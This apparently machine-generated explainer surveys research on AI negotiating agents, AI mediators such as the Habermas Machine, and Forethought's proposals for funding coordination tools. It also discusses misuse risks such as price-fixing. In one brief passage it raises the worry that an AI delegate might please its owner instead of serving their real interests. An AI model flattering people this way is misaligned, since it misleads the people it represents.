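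Similar scores can also come from different ways of bargaining. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then gave language models the same chips and values. In the medium-difficulty version, the people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain and the best model 62%. The people proposed trades that looked fair, but others in their group often turned them down. The models made more generous offers, which other models usually accepted. People traded only with people and models only with models, so the study didn't test how the generous models would fare against a person who took advantage of them.

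### Agents that trade real belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them. Claude first interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each then got an agent with $100 to spend. The employees could not intervene once trading began. Their agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

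Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, only one of which counted. In two of them, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Comparing the versions showed how the same trade could have turned out, which real negotiations don't reveal. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

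On average, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median item cost $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals almost equally fair. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another. After seeing the results from all four markets, 17 of them preferred the results Opus got and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. Customer satisfaction may therefore be a poor way to check negotiating agents, because people can be content with a deal that a better agent would have improved.

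The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. An agent that misunderstands what its owner wants can't make up for it by bargaining well. Still, 46% of participants said they would pay for a similar service, so there may be demand.

Vaccaro and colleagues report that by 2022, Walmart was using a system from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff had no time to handle individually. Facebook Marketplace now has tools that help sellers draft replies and offers to several buyers. The demand explanation predicts that AI would be adopted first in commercial settings like these. But adoption doesn't show that demand has made the agents skilful. Liu and colleagues describe current systems as mainly making conversations easier, with little attention to strategy.

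Companies may also have to tell these agents more than they would tell an experienced employee. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI suppliers bargained with human retailers. The AI suppliers behaved much like human ones, but their behaviour was stable only after someone specified the lowest profit they should accept.

### Mediators that work for everyone

A mediator should be judged by how well it serves the whole group, which makes scoring harder. Google DeepMind partly solved this for one task with the Habermas Machine, which writes statements that people with different opinions can support. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

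1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the winners.
5. The members rank the winning statements and criticize the group's favourite, and the system uses their comments to write a new set.

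The developers trained the predicting model on rankings from real participants. They didn't have to decide what makes a compromise good, because they could ask the people it was meant for. This predictor and the simulated vote contributed most to the system's success. For this part of mediation, the right data mattered more than general ability. The predictor was small and fairly old, but it beat a much larger general model that had no special training on people's rankings.

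According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), 5,734 UK residents took part. They rated the AI's statements higher than human mediators' statements for quality, clarity and fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's version. Groups were also less divided afterwards.

Agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on a deal, because nobody has to give up money or territory. The groups had at most five members, who never spoke to each other directly, and the Habermas Machine did not check whether their claims were true. Tessler and colleagues warn that rewarding approval in very large groups might produce bland statements. They also don't know whether people who hadn't built trust in one another would keep supporting their agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites the objection that discussion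 isn't always meant to reach agreement, in which case the system may be optimizing the wrong thing.

Hale and Gratch's experiment, a dispute over a jersey, comes closer to a negotiation with something at stake. In it, 164 human sellers each argued with an AI buyer. Some had a GPT-5 mediator, some had one of 50 human mediators recruited online, and some had none. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human ones did and suggested many more trades, but there was only marginal evidence that they helped the two sides find more valuable deals. The human mediators were novices, so the experiment doesn't show how AI compares with professionals.

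Both kinds of mediator could see how the two sides had divided their points, which real disputants might not reveal. An AI can sometimes infer such preferences. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested a system that talks to people before mediation begins. The system's error in inferring their preferences was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for human mediators, and the system and the human mediators produced similar gains in reported trust and confidence. But people have more reason to mislead an opponent than to mislead a mediator who is there to help them.

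For larger groups, people's time may be the scarcest resource. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to write their views and read the results. It proposes giving each person an AI representative to deliberate for them. That would save time, but a representative could repeat the snowboard mistake with someone's political opinion.

### Matching remedies to causes

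Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that people can speed up particular AI applications without waiting for companies to get around to them. Forethought is a research organization concerned with risks to humanity's survival and long-term future, and it considers forecasting and negotiation tools especially useful for managing those risks. It suggests collecting specialized data, devising better ways to score the work, building scaffolds, persuading AI companies and governments to devote computing power to these tools, and removing obstacles that have nothing to do with AI. The best choice depends on what is holding a tool back:

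| Main obstacle | Remedy | For negotiation | For forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Better scoring | Simulated bargains that reward joint gains, plus follow-up interviews with real parties | More scored questions, especially about the effects of policies |
| Demand | Funded buyers | Contracts for tools that serve mediators or public bodies | Paid forecasts on questions that no trader cares about |
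| Data | Shared records | Transcripts with each side's private priorities, released with permission | Past forecasts with the evidence and reasoning behind them |
| Adoption | Trusted interfaces | Clear loyalties, secure handling of secrets, and approval before a deal is final | Visible sources and a public track record |

More simulated price haggling would probably do little to improve negotiation tools, since researchers already have plenty of it. The experiments with people suggest a greater need to know what each side wants and whether it is still happy with the deal months later. Records of real negotiations that include this information would help with both data and scoring. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025), an article for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, also suggests collecting examples of past mistakes in negotiation and forecasting.

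Forecasting already has a good basic way to score predictions and many capable hobbyists, so funded buyers and harder questions may be more useful. Qureshi expects companies to build forecasting tools for financial trading anyway, but sees much less commercial pressure to build them for other purposes.

Adoption could hold back either tool even if the AI is good enough. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a system in which each side would have an AI delegate, and the delegates would communicate through a neutral mediator that could receive both sides' secrets without passing them on. Forethought says that current systems aren't secure enough for high-stakes talks, and that nobody yet knows how to ensure a delegate serves a person's real interests instead of just pleasing them. It suggests starting with small matters, such as the temperature of an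 office.

### How much time funders could gain

Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. For fashionable or obviously profitable applications, it thinks the gain might be "only a few months or weeks." Those that are harder to imagine or have few paying customers could arrive many months or even years sooner. By that reasoning, a funder would gain more time by supporting tools for mediators than another purchasing agent.

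Forecasting bots offer a rough check on these figures, since a good scaffold improved their performance about as much as nine months of progress in general models did. Forethought accepts that new models may soon make such work obsolete, but argues that a short lead could still matter if it came at a critical time. For example, a tool that could verify compliance with an AI treaty would be much more useful before countries built the systems they wanted to limit than six months afterward.

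Forethought recommends that about 30% of people working on existential risk focus on this kind of project now. Qureshi is more cautious and suggests a few hundred people, because it is unclear which projects would help. Work on forecasting might also make AI better at planning, which could make a dangerous system more capable.

### Harmful uses of coordination tools

Tools that help people cooperate can also help them cooperate against others. Forethought warns that small groups could use these tools to gain power and keep it. Companies could use them to fix prices, criminals to organize, and plotters to plan a coup. AI that makes commitments believable could also make threats believable and lock people into decisions they later regret.

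Tools that serve only one side cause a more ordinary problem. If large companies have agents like the one Liu and colleagues trained and their customers have weaker ones, the companies could take most of the value from each deal, and *Project Deal* suggests that many customers wouldn't notice. Qureshi recommends making good tools widely available so that no group gains too great an advantage. That would help customers bargain with companies, but it wouldn't protect third parties from deals made at their expense.

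Privacy makes these harms harder to prevent. Rival governments may need a mediator that can keep their secrets, but price-fixing companies would want the same protection. Forethought has no settled answer. It supports only carefully chosen versions of the technology and expects companies to build some of the riskier ones anyway.
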